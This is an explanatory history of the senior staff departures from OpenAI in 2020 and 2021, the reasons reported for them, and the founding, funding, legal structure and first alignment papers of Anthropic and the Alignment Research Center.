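# The departures from OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 and the founding of Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center

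## Who left OpenAI, and when?

Between December 2020 and early 2021, a group of senior researchers and policy staff left OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco. Most of them founded or joined Anthropic, a new company announced in May 2021. Paul Christiano left separately. He had led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want, and he later founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Jan Leike joined OpenAI from the London laboratory DeepMind and took over the alignment team. Several of the people who left had built GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known system at the time, and several had worked on AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, which includes alignment, misuse and policy.

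### OpenAI in 2019 and 2020

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its research soon needed far more computing power than the founders had planned for, and in March 2019 the post *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) announced a new structure to raise the money. Most of the staff moved into a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a limited return. The limit for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. Anything above the limit would go to the original non-profit, whose board controlled the company. About 100 people worked there on capabilities, safety and policy. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the co-founders who signed the post, wrote that the company would work on new technology rather than commercial products.

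OpenAI (2019) announced in July that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider. Brockman wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover costs but would change the laboratory's focus, so OpenAI would license some of its technology instead.

That plan lasted less than a year. In June 2020 OpenAI opened a private test of its API, an interface that let other companies' software send text to OpenAI's models and get text back (OpenAI, 2020). The company said that selling access this way would pay for research, safety and policy work, let it cut off customers who misused the models, and help it learn how such systems behave in real use. In September OpenAI, which by then called the API its first commercial product, also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

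GPT-3, the most powerful model behind the API, is a language model. Language models are trained to predict text, and can then answer questions, write and follow instructions. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that this is ten times as many as any earlier model of the same general design. Until then, developers had usually retrained a model on thousands of examples for each new task. With GPT-3, they could type a few examples into the prompt without retraining it. On a set of trivia questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score matched the best specially trained systems. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and logical inference.

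### Human feedback and scaling laws

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way of training a system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second neural network learned to predict those choices by giving each clip a score, R. The basic model assumes that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

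exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)),

so equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of one point means a chance of about 73%. The system then practised to earn high predicted scores, which produced new clips for people to compare, and so on round the loop. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. With a language model, people compare pieces of writing in place of clips.

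Scaling laws are measured regularities in how a model's prediction error falls as model size, data and computation grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the error, or loss, followed a power law in each of the three quantities. For model size the fit was

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. To halve the loss along this curve would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters, so the returns are small, but they held steady over six orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. A laboratory could therefore estimate how much a larger model would gain before paying for it.

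Kaplan and colleagues also recommended spending most of any extra computation on a bigger model. By their estimate, ten times the computation called for a model about five times as large and only about twice the data. DeepMind researchers revised this in 2022 in favour of more data, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) addresses the difference between the two estimates. In 2020 the advice favoured a model like GPT-3. Brown and colleagues cited the smooth trend in the loss as a reason to expect that larger models would also be better at learning from examples in the prompt, and they tested this on a model more than a hundred times larger than any in the scaling study.

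Some people at OpenAI worked on both safety and scaling. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote the human-feedback paper, the scaling laws paper and the GPT-3 paper, and Amodei had led a safety team at OpenAI before he ran its research. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Amodei and his sister Daniela explained why they thought the two belonged together. Daniela Amodei said that models of different sizes have different safety problems, since a small model asked the same question repeatedly may give incoherent answers, while a larger one can give a false answer that is much harder to pin down. Dario Amodei added that abilities can appear abruptly even while the loss falls smoothly. In his example, a model with five billion parameters always failed at adding two three-digit numbers, and one with a hundred billion got 70 or 80% of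 such sums right. On this view, studying the safety problems of large models requires having a large model. The siblings were by then running a company built on that idea, which is a reason to treat their explanation with some caution, but the papers' author lists show that people at OpenAI were combining the two interests well before Anthropic existed.

### The departures

OpenAI told its staff at a meeting in December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. It announced his departure publicly on 29 December in a post titled *Organizational update from OpenAI*. Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues", whom the post did not name, were planning a new project that would probably involve less product development and more research (OpenAI, 2020). In the post, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he looked forward to working with the new group, and Amodei told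 his coworkers that everyone shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence.

The post that reported a group leaving for a project with less product work also announced a reorganisation. Mira Murati, who had led the launch of the API, became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. OpenAI said the change would integrate research, product and safety more closely. Altman called safety a company-wide priority and a key part of Murati's new role. Murati described using the models carefully in products as a way to gain experience with safe deployment.

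Jack Clark and Chris Olah announced their own departures on Twitter that week. Others followed with less notice.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | Announced 29 December 2020 |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Announced the same week |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability, research into what happens inside a trained model | Announced the same week |
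| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | December 2020 |
| Tom Brown | First author of the GPT-3 paper | Around the turn of the year |
| Ben Mann | Second author of the GPT-3 paper | Around the turn of the year |
| Sam McCandlish | Joint leader of the scaling laws research | Around the turn of the year |
| Tom Henighan | Technical staff, safety and scaling laws | Around the turn of the year |
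| Nicholas Joseph | Technical staff | January 2021 |
| Amanda Askell | Policy team, GPT-3 author | February 2021 |
| Paul Christiano | Head of the language model alignment team | Announced January 2021 |

Some of these dates are firmer than others. OpenAI gave a date only for Dario Amodei's departure. The months for Daniela Amodei, Joseph and Askell come from their LinkedIn profiles, and the timing for Brown, Mann, McCandlish and Henighan comes from second-hand reports at the time. Where everyone went is much better established. In December 2021, Anthropic published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues, and its author list includes everyone in the table except Christiano and Daniela Amodei, who became Anthropic's president.

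Christiano did not go with them. When the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that now controls OpenAI's business, appointed him to its board in September 2026, it said he had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, succeeded him. Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, said that Leike had worked at DeepMind for four years, on human feedback among other things, before joining OpenAI in early 2021. Leike's arrival became known in January, the month Christiano announced he was leaving.

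The departures worried people who followed AI safety from outside. One online commenter wrote that losing Olah and Clark as well as Amodei made OpenAI look worse for AI risk, and that much now depended on what Christiano and his team did. When Christiano left too, another wondered what alignment research remained at OpenAI and whether it would influence the rest of the lab. Someone replied that OpenAI had just hired Leike to lead it.

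### How many people left

OpenAI's "handful" is the lowest of three published figures. Daniela Amodei said in the Future of Life Institute interview that Anthropic's original team was "seven people who moved over together from OpenAI". Keach Hagey wrote in a Wall Street Journal investigation, which To Vima republished in March 2026, that the Amodei siblings and "nearly a dozen other employees" had left.

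The figures are compatible because they describe different groups. The seven people at the start were Dario Amodei and six colleagues, which is a handful. Hagey counted everyone who left OpenAI around then, including people outside the first team. The table has eight people besides the siblings and Christiano. Three more bring that to eleven: Jared Kaplan, a Johns Hopkins physicist who also worked with OpenAI, and Danny Hernandez and Kamal Ndousse, who both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Eleven fits "nearly a dozen", though Hagey did not list the names and may have counted a slightly different group.

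The 2017 human-feedback paper had six authors. By the end of 2021 they worked at four organisations, and no single laboratory had RLHF to itself. Dario Amodei and Brown were at Anthropic, Christiano was at ARC, and Leike was at OpenAI, which had hired him from DeepMind that year. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was still there, and Miljan Martic, who had also listed DeepMind as his employer on the paper, probably was too. Amodei and Christiano were the only two who had listed OpenAI, and both had left.

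The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors. Eight of them are also among the 22 listed on Anthropic's paper of December 2021: Dario Amodei, Askell, Brown, Clark, Henighan, Kaplan, Mann and McCandlish. Brown and Mann were two of the four people who shared first credit for GPT-3. The scaling laws paper, which had helped show why a model of that size was worth building, had ten authors. Five of them went to Anthropic, including Kaplan and McCandlish, who had led the research. OpenAI kept most of the people who had built GPT-3, among them Sutskever and Alec Radford, whose earlier research had started the GPT series.

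Counts like these are crude. Kaplan gave both Johns Hopkins and OpenAI as his affiliations, so "left OpenAI" describes his move only loosely. The count of eight also leaves out people who were not GPT-3 authors: Olah, Joseph, Daniela Amodei and Christiano. Yet Christiano was OpenAI's head of alignment, and Daniela Amodei, by Hagey's account, had led the language project jointly with Radford. A GPT-3 author missing from Anthropic's paper may also have left OpenAI.

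The departures look very different when counted by team. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, published *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* in August 2022, partly to correct the belief that most of its alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. The main alignment group at the time of the split, called the Reflection team, had seven members. When Hilton wrote, four were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic. He agreed, however, that most interpretability research at OpenAI had stopped after Olah left. Altman and Murati reviewed a draft of the post, and in March 2026 Hilton added a warning that OpenAI and its leaders tend to make misleading statements. The figures for the Reflection team are easier to trust than the post's general opinions because all seven members are named on a published paper.

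Hilton also noted that this fact alone did not give a complete picture of the split. Some of OpenAI's safety-minded staff worked outside the Reflection team, in engineering, scaling and policy. The people who went to Anthropic came mostly from those jobs, and the two vice presidents who had overseen safety work went too. Among the policy staff, Clark and Askell left, while Miles Brundage stayed until October 2024. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* describes him as one of the last of the company's early safety-focused employees by that time.

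## Why did Anthropic's founders leave?

Anthropic's founders have given harsher reasons for leaving OpenAI over time. In 2022 they said they had wanted to pursue a research idea together. By 2026 Dario Amodei was accusing OpenAI's leaders of dishonesty. The terms of their departure may partly explain the change. In September 2026 the journalist Kevin Roose, who had interviewed more than 150 people, reported in The Atlantic that the two sides had agreed not to disparage each other in public. If so, the founders' mild early explanations are poor evidence of what they privately thought. *一场改变AI格局的决裂* (2026), by Long Yue (龙玥), summarizes Roose's article in detail in Chinese.

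### A focused research bet

In March 2022, Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that the founders had wanted to make "a focused research bet" with a small group who shared one view of AI research and safety. The bet was on pursuing safety and scaling together, and Dario Amodei said the group had already been making it inside OpenAI. They eventually concluded that they wanted an organisation devoted entirely to that bet, which could make every strategic decision with it in mind.

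The group's history supports the siblings' account, though they were recruiting when they gave it and had good reason to sound positive. Most of Anthropic's early employees had worked together before, at OpenAI, at Google Brain or in physics, and the idea of starting a company seems to predate the worst quarrels. According to Long, Amodei considered moving to DeepMind in 2019, and Jared Kaplan, the physicist who had led the scaling laws research, suggested that he take everyone who cared about safety and start a company instead.

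A shared research plan explains why the founders wanted to work together, but not why they could no longer do so at OpenAI, where the Amodei siblings already ran research and safety.

### Microsoft and commercial products

The earliest published explanation appeared in the Financial Times on 28 May 2021. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the split, who said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. Matuschak quotes the sentence in *Anthropic AI* (2023). The two people spoke within months of the events, but because they were anonymous, readers cannot tell which side they were on or what they had seen for themselves.

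On the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024, Amodei said it was false that the group had left because it disliked the Microsoft deal, although there had been many discussions about exactly how to do the deal. He also denied that they had objected to commercialisation. They had built GPT-3, the model that OpenAI sold, and he had worked on selling it. He said the disagreement was about how to bring powerful AI into the world in a way that was cautious and honest and that earned trust. Anthropic was by then selling its own models, so objecting to commercialisation itself would have been awkward for him.

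The dates support his account of the Microsoft deal. Microsoft invested in July 2019. Later that year Amodei asked for a promotion to vice president of research, and in November Altman told the board that he had agreed to it, as Hagey reports in *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* (2026). Amodei then stayed for another year.

Roose's reporting suggests that Amodei objected to how Altman handled the negotiations with Microsoft, rather than to taking Microsoft's money. OpenAI's charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start helping, any safer project that comes along to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The most likely way to keep that promise would be for the other project to buy OpenAI, so Amodei insisted that Microsoft should have no power to veto a sale. Altman told him that Microsoft had refused this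 condition. Long writes that Amodei believed Altman had either conceded the point to close the deal or never raised it, and had then lied about it.

His denial about commercialisation is harder to reconcile with the reporting. Long also writes that Amodei resented the decision to commercialise OpenAI, because the laboratory had set out to work without needing to earn a financial return. Amodei may have disliked the decision but helped to carry it out anyway. In a memo from his last weeks at OpenAI, he argued that a quarter of an ideal AI company's work should be commercial, which suggests that he objected to how much commercial work OpenAI was doing.

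### Disagreements over safety

The best-known explanation is that OpenAI did not take safety seriously enough. In a July 2023 interview, which appears in Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei gave a similar explanation without criticizing OpenAI. He said a group there believed two things more strongly than most of their colleagues did. They thought that models would keep getting better with more computation, almost without end, and that computation alone would not give a model good values, so alignment research was needed too. He was blunter in private. According to Long, during OpenAI's boardroom crisis that November, an Anthropic communications executive asked him to delete a Slack message in which he had called Altman and OpenAI "evil".

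Karen Hao, a journalist who is critical of both companies, writes in her 2025 book on OpenAI (in the chapter *Gods and Demons*) that Amodei and his co-founders "fundamentally disagreed" with Altman and other executives over how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilisation. She links their view to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that counts rogue AI among the gravest threats to humanity. Many of OpenAI's safety staff were early followers.

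A dispute at OpenAI in 2017 supports her view. Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, was pulling back, and the laboratory needed money. Hagey traces the dispute to an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired. The adviser proposed that OpenAI could help AI companies, and eventually governments, to coordinate. Greg Brockman thought OpenAI could use this idea to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting.

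In Roose's version, which is based on five people's accounts, Ilya Sutskever helped devise the plan, under which governments would have bid against each other for rights to the technology. Brockman and Sutskever reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI away from any private company, so OpenAI might as well sell it first. In December 2017 Amodei wrote to them and other executives that the plan would intensify an arms race and undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy, and might lead to human rights atrocities.

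An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this, telling The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country. According to another Chinese summary of Roose's article, QbitAI's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), the leaders began with the idea of a coalition of countries that would develop AGI together and share the benefits, which later turned into the idea of countries paying to compete for early access. This change would explain part of the disagreement, but the spokesperson's denial still conflicts with what the five people said about the later stage. Amodei's email is the best evidence that he objected on safety grounds, because he wrote it three years before he had a rival company to promote.

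Hagey reports that Brockman came to see an argument from early 2016 as an example of a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. He had argued about AI with Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who later joined OpenAI's board and married Daniela Amodei. Brockman thought the people building AI should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. The other two doubted it was wise to broadcast the boldest forecasts, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. Brockman concluded that they did not want the public to know. He has a large financial interest in how people see the split, since he holds about $30 billion of OpenAI shares, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026).

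Most of OpenAI's main alignment team was still there in August 2022, which is also evidence against the simplest form of the safety explanation. Evidently, not everyone whose whole job was alignment found the company intolerable. Some colleagues also resented the way Amodei argued. One told Roose that Amodei would simply declare that OpenAI had to do something because it was morally right, and that "because safety" became a shortcut to winning any argument.

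### Distrust of Sam Altman

In *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman*, a June 2026 Bloomberg Originals video, Amodei said he had disagreed with OpenAI about safety, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave". He said people at Anthropic disagreed with him too. He found it very hard to stay at OpenAI because he felt that the people in charge were not honest and did not hold the values they professed.

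This is the most direct answer any founder has given, but Amodei gave it when Anthropic stood to gain from it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June and that OpenAI followed a week later. Hagey had reported in March that Anthropic's staff privately talked about presenting the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals.

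There are, however, reports of specific incidents from before the split. In early 2018, after Musk left, Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever as leaders. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that those two would not be in charge, and Altman did. Amodei then learned from Brockman that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if he did a bad job. Amodei saw a contradiction between the two promises, though Altman may not have.

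While OpenAI was testing GPT-3 privately, Amodei asked Altman which customers it had approved and received a list. He later said he had found a longer list, which Altman had not mentioned. Long writes that by then Amodei was keeping a record of the times he thought Altman had misled him.

The most damaging story dates from early 2020. Altman summoned the Amodeis to a meeting and accused them of scheming against him by getting colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Altman said another senior executive had told him, so Daniela Amodei called in the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began shouting at him. Hagey drew on interviews with current and former employees of both companies but does not give Altman's version of the meeting.

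Hao's account shows how distrust and worry about safety could reinforce each other. She writes that Amodei thought Altman told people whatever would win their agreement and that they found out too late. At most companies that would be an ordinary management problem, but Amodei believed OpenAI was building something that could endanger humanity, so he saw the behaviour as a danger in itself. This fits his remark to Bloomberg reasonably well. He could live with disagreements about safety as long as he trusted the person who would settle them.

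Other people later made similar complaints, some of them under oath. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, covers a 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023. In it he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, and he confirmed in the deposition that this had been his view. Sutskever had been on the other side from Amodei in the disputes of 2017 and 2018, so he was not repeating an ally's grievance. He also owned about $7 billion of OpenAI shares by the time of the trial. But most of the memo's screenshots came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and he had not checked some of her claims with the people they concerned. He said he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters.

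Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former board members also criticised Altman's honesty at the trial in May 2026. The former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov had told the court in 2025 that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about agreements that barred departing employees from criticising the company. Markov was working at Anthropic by then (Fortune, 2025). All this evidence concerns later events. It makes Amodei's complaints more believable but doesn't prove any of them.

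Altman remembered OpenAI's early years more warmly when he testified at the same trial. Asked about Musk's offer to put in a lot of money, he said that he had "really wanted to stand up for Greg and Ilya" and that team spirit was among the most special things about OpenAI, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). In Hagey's account, Altman soon agreed with Amodei that the staff had no faith in the two men. He may have meant both, since a manager can defend colleagues against an outsider and still doubt them as leaders.

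OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about the family and professional ties between Altman's critics on the board and Anthropic. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman in 2023, had a connection to Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation associated with Karnofsky. Altman returned within days. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) reports that an independent review attributed his removal to a breakdown in trust. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* (2026) goes further, reporting that the investigation cleared him of being manipulative and dishonest.

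### Power and credit

Hagey accepts that the founders left over safety, but adds that they were also fighting over power and credit. One early grievance had little to do with safety, power or credit. In 2017 Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to list every employee's contributions, and between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei thought this was needlessly cruel.

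The next fight was over language models. After Alec Radford's early work on GPT, Brockman wanted to join the project. Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him out, and Altman took Brockman's side. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman in. At a staff meeting, Dario gave a list of reasons for excluding Brockman, including that Radford did not want to work with him, which mortified Radford. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave in. The Amodeis thought that larger language models would shape the future of AI, so the dispute over who ran the project was partly about how OpenAI would develop the technology.

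Other quarrels look more like ordinary office politics. Amodei told people that Altman underplayed Amodei's role. He was annoyed that Brockman went on a podcast to discuss OpenAI's charter, though Amodei had contributed more to it. In 2018 he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman hadn't told him they were going to meet Barack Obama. When Altman promoted Amodei in 2019, he promised him the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and told the board that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". OpenAI's leaders evidently also had complaints about how Amodei treated other people's work.

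By March 2020, relations among OpenAI's executives were so bad that Altman asked them to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman, who read the review beforehand, called it "tough but fair". She rebutted it point by point, and the argument became so intense that Brockman offered to withdraw the review. That same year, according to Long, Daniela and her brother Dario gathered an inner circle of safety-minded colleagues with their own private Slack channels. Altman was right that a faction was forming, though he may have been wrong to suspect a plot.

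These details come from people with grudges, and OpenAI's staff have as much reason as Anthropic's to make the other side look petty. Long's summary contradicts Hagey's judgement, saying that Amodei left because he could not trust OpenAI's management, not for money or position. When the board fired Altman in 2023, Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about a merger that might have put Amodei in charge of OpenAI, according to Drew (2025), in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. This is consistent with both accounts, since it would make sense if Altman had been the obstacle or if Amodei wanted to run OpenAI himself. It is harder to explain if Amodei had left mainly because OpenAI sold products, since it was selling far more of them by 2023.

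### The exit negotiations

Late in 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei replied that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. A year earlier he had agreed to report to Altman. Reporting to the board would have protected him from a chief executive he distrusted, but it would also have given him more power. According to Roose, Amodei also demanded that the safety team be able to veto new product releases. He expected Altman to refuse but hoped the demand would at least force him to compromise.

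Meanwhile the seven founders had set up a secret Slack channel called BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". They used it to discuss which researchers to take with them, where to find money and how many processors they would need, according to QbitAI. When it was clear that Altman would not meet Amodei's terms, they hired lawyers. Daniela Amodei led the talks, which the group called "The Divorce".

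The two sides promised not to disparage each other and agreed that the founders could take some internal research documents. The founders could also recruit the OpenAI employees they wanted for a few weeks, in return for a promise not to poach any more for a year. This may be why several people followed in early 2021, after the seven founders had announced their departure. At the end of the December staff meeting, just after Jack Clark had typed "I love you all" into the chat, OpenAI removed all seven from the call, closed their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops.

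## What was Anthropic set up to do, and who paid for it?

The founders announced Anthropic on 28 May 2021, about five months after OpenAI ended their access to its systems. Anthropic (2021) described itself as an AI safety and research company and said it had raised $124 million in a Series A, a company's first large round of investment in exchange for shares. It planned to make large AI models more reliable, develop tools for understanding them, and find ways to build human feedback more closely into their development and use.

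Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the goal was to make the research advances needed for "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", and then to deploy those systems in a way that benefits people. He expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term". Anthropic did not promise to stay out of the market, but it gave no date for selling anything.

### The first investors

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. He had also helped found two organisations that work on threats to human survival, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. The institute and Anthropic therefore had a backer in common when the institute's podcast interviewed the Amodei siblings in 2022.

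Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz was the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky had co-founded and which made grants for AI safety research. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation now called Polaris Ventures, also funded work on risks from AI. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt seemed more like an ordinary technology investor. The remaining named investor was James McClave, whom AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) linked to the company Infotech.

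Anthropic did not name any venture capital firms among its investors. People who already feared what AI might do had more reason than most to be patient if the company held back a product. Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that the founders had been lucky to find investors who liked this about Anthropic. Those investors were still buying shares and would make money if the company did.

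Eleven months after its first round, Anthropic, by then about 40 people, raised another $580 million to build the computing infrastructure for large experiments. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent donor to effective altruist causes, led this round. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. Anthropic's first $700 million came largely from a small circle of rich people who shared its founders' worries. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

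### Why a safety company wanted large models

The founders needed so much money because they believed that some safety problems appear only in large models. In support, they cited sudden jumps in arithmetic ability and false answers that are hard to pin down. Dario Amodei also pointed out that the models are so open-ended that hundreds of people might use one for days before anybody asks it about cricket, and until then nobody knows whether it will answer correctly or make something up. Harmful behaviour, such as sympathising with neo-Nazis, might go unnoticed in the same way.

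Researchers cannot study these problems in small models if small models do not have them. They need models reasonably close to the best in existence. Amodei compared such models to a computer cluster or an office, which any laboratory needs whatever its aims. He said that a newly trained model was "blank" and probably unaligned, and that what researchers did with it afterwards was the work that mattered. But training one was becoming almost prohibitively expensive, as Daniela Amodei noted, and universities were already struggling to keep up. A safety organisation that wanted its own large models would therefore have to raise money on the scale of a technology company.

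The argument is weakest where it moves from needing large models to needing to build them. Amodei himself said that some safety research requires "building or having access to" large models and that some interpretability research may require neither. Christiano's ARC, for example, began with theory. To substitute for building models, however, access would have had to go well beyond what OpenAI sold. Its API only let customers send and receive text, while a laboratory with its own models can examine their internal workings, change how it trains them and compare versions of different sizes.

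Anthropic planned to use this freedom to try several methods at once. If two methods each catch 90% of a model's bad behaviour and fail independently, only 10% of 10%, or 1%, gets past both. Amodei called this the "P-squared problem", because two independent methods that each fail with probability P fail together with probability P². The second method adds nothing if it misses the same cases as the first, and two methods applied to the same model could easily fail for the same reason.

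### Three-quarters public good

In the memo from his last weeks at OpenAI, according to Hagey, Amodei distinguished between "market" companies and "public-good" companies. A market company, such as OpenAI, expected to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including artificial general intelligence. A public-good company would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities that such technology creates. He thought the ideal company would be 75% public good and 25% market.

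Hagey does not say what the percentages measured. This matters because a company could spend a quarter of its staff's time on products and still get nearly all its income from them.

### How a public benefit corporation works

The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may legally weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Daniela Amodei said they chose this form mainly for its flexibility, because it let Anthropic do only research for a while and sell products later. Her brother Dario thought the legal details might matter less than the signal to investors and staff about what to expect.

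Anthropic is a public benefit corporation incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit stated in its founding certificate. Anthropic's 2021 certificate, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), committed the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". The company later changed the wording, and in November 2026 Anthropic (2026) described its mission as responsible development "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Both versions give the directors wide discretion in deciding how to pursue the stated benefit.

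Daniela Amodei said that if Anthropic considered a language model unsafe, it could hold the model back for more research, whereas an ordinary company's shareholders might sue if it refused to sell the model. She also said, noting that she was not a lawyer, that the public benefit would legally take priority if it ever conflicted with profit. In fact, the law allows directors to put the public first but only requires them to balance the different interests. If their decision is informed and disinterested, a court will accept it unless no sensible person would have made it. Directors who favoured profit would have much the same protection.

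Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so the public cannot enforce it. Those shareholders must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, at least 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but its board chooses the standards and need not publish the report.

The legal form does protect directors, however. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) describes a Delaware ruling from July 2026 that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to get shareholders the highest price, even when control of the company changes hands. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explains that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's high offer in 2022, even if they had thought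 him the wrong owner, whereas a public benefit corporation could refuse such an offer. OpenAI has since become a public benefit corporation too, so the form no longer sets Anthropic apart.

### The first papers

Anthropic sold nothing in 2021, and the papers it published that December closely followed the plan. Askell and colleagues wanted to know how far simple methods could turn a raw language model into an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". They trained seven models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the last. The largest was less than a third the size of GPT-3.

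Their simplest method was a long prompt. Two of the researchers wrote 14 imaginary conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The assistant never had to refuse a dangerous request in these conversations, but models given the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour. The team also wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse answer. The prompt made the models more likely to favour the better answer, and it helped larger models more.

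When the team tested the models on writing Python code, the prompt made the small ones worse but improved those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Without the prompt, larger models produced more toxic text. These results are good evidence for the founders' argument, because a laboratory with only small models might have concluded that making a model safer always makes it less capable. On a different test, predicting a missing word, the prompt slightly lowered performance at every size.

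A long prompt takes up space and computation each time someone uses the model. The researchers therefore trained a copy to behave as though it had already read the prompt, a technique they called context distillation. The training minimises

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ),

where p₀(X | C) is the original model's probability for a text X after it has read the prompt C, and p_θ(X) is the copy's probability for the same text without the prompt. D_KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and equals zero when they match. Training the copy on the prompt itself would have a different effect. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 expects 64 next, but a model trained on that list does not begin every conversation expecting 64. Context distillation worked nearly as well as the prompt, though people who compared the two preferred the prompted version about 53% of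 the time.

Askell and colleagues also compared training models to imitate good answers with training them to tell better answers from worse ones, as in RLHF. Learning from comparisons worked much better than imitation when answers varied in quality, as summaries do, but about as well when answers were simply right or wrong. Training models first on public ratings from sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit reduced how much new human feedback they needed.

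Some of the tests were too easy on the models. The models scored best on honesty even though they readily invented facts in conversation, a result the researchers called "a bit ironic". Anthropic then trained an assistant with RLHF, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its researchers still worried that their methods might align a model only "on the surface".

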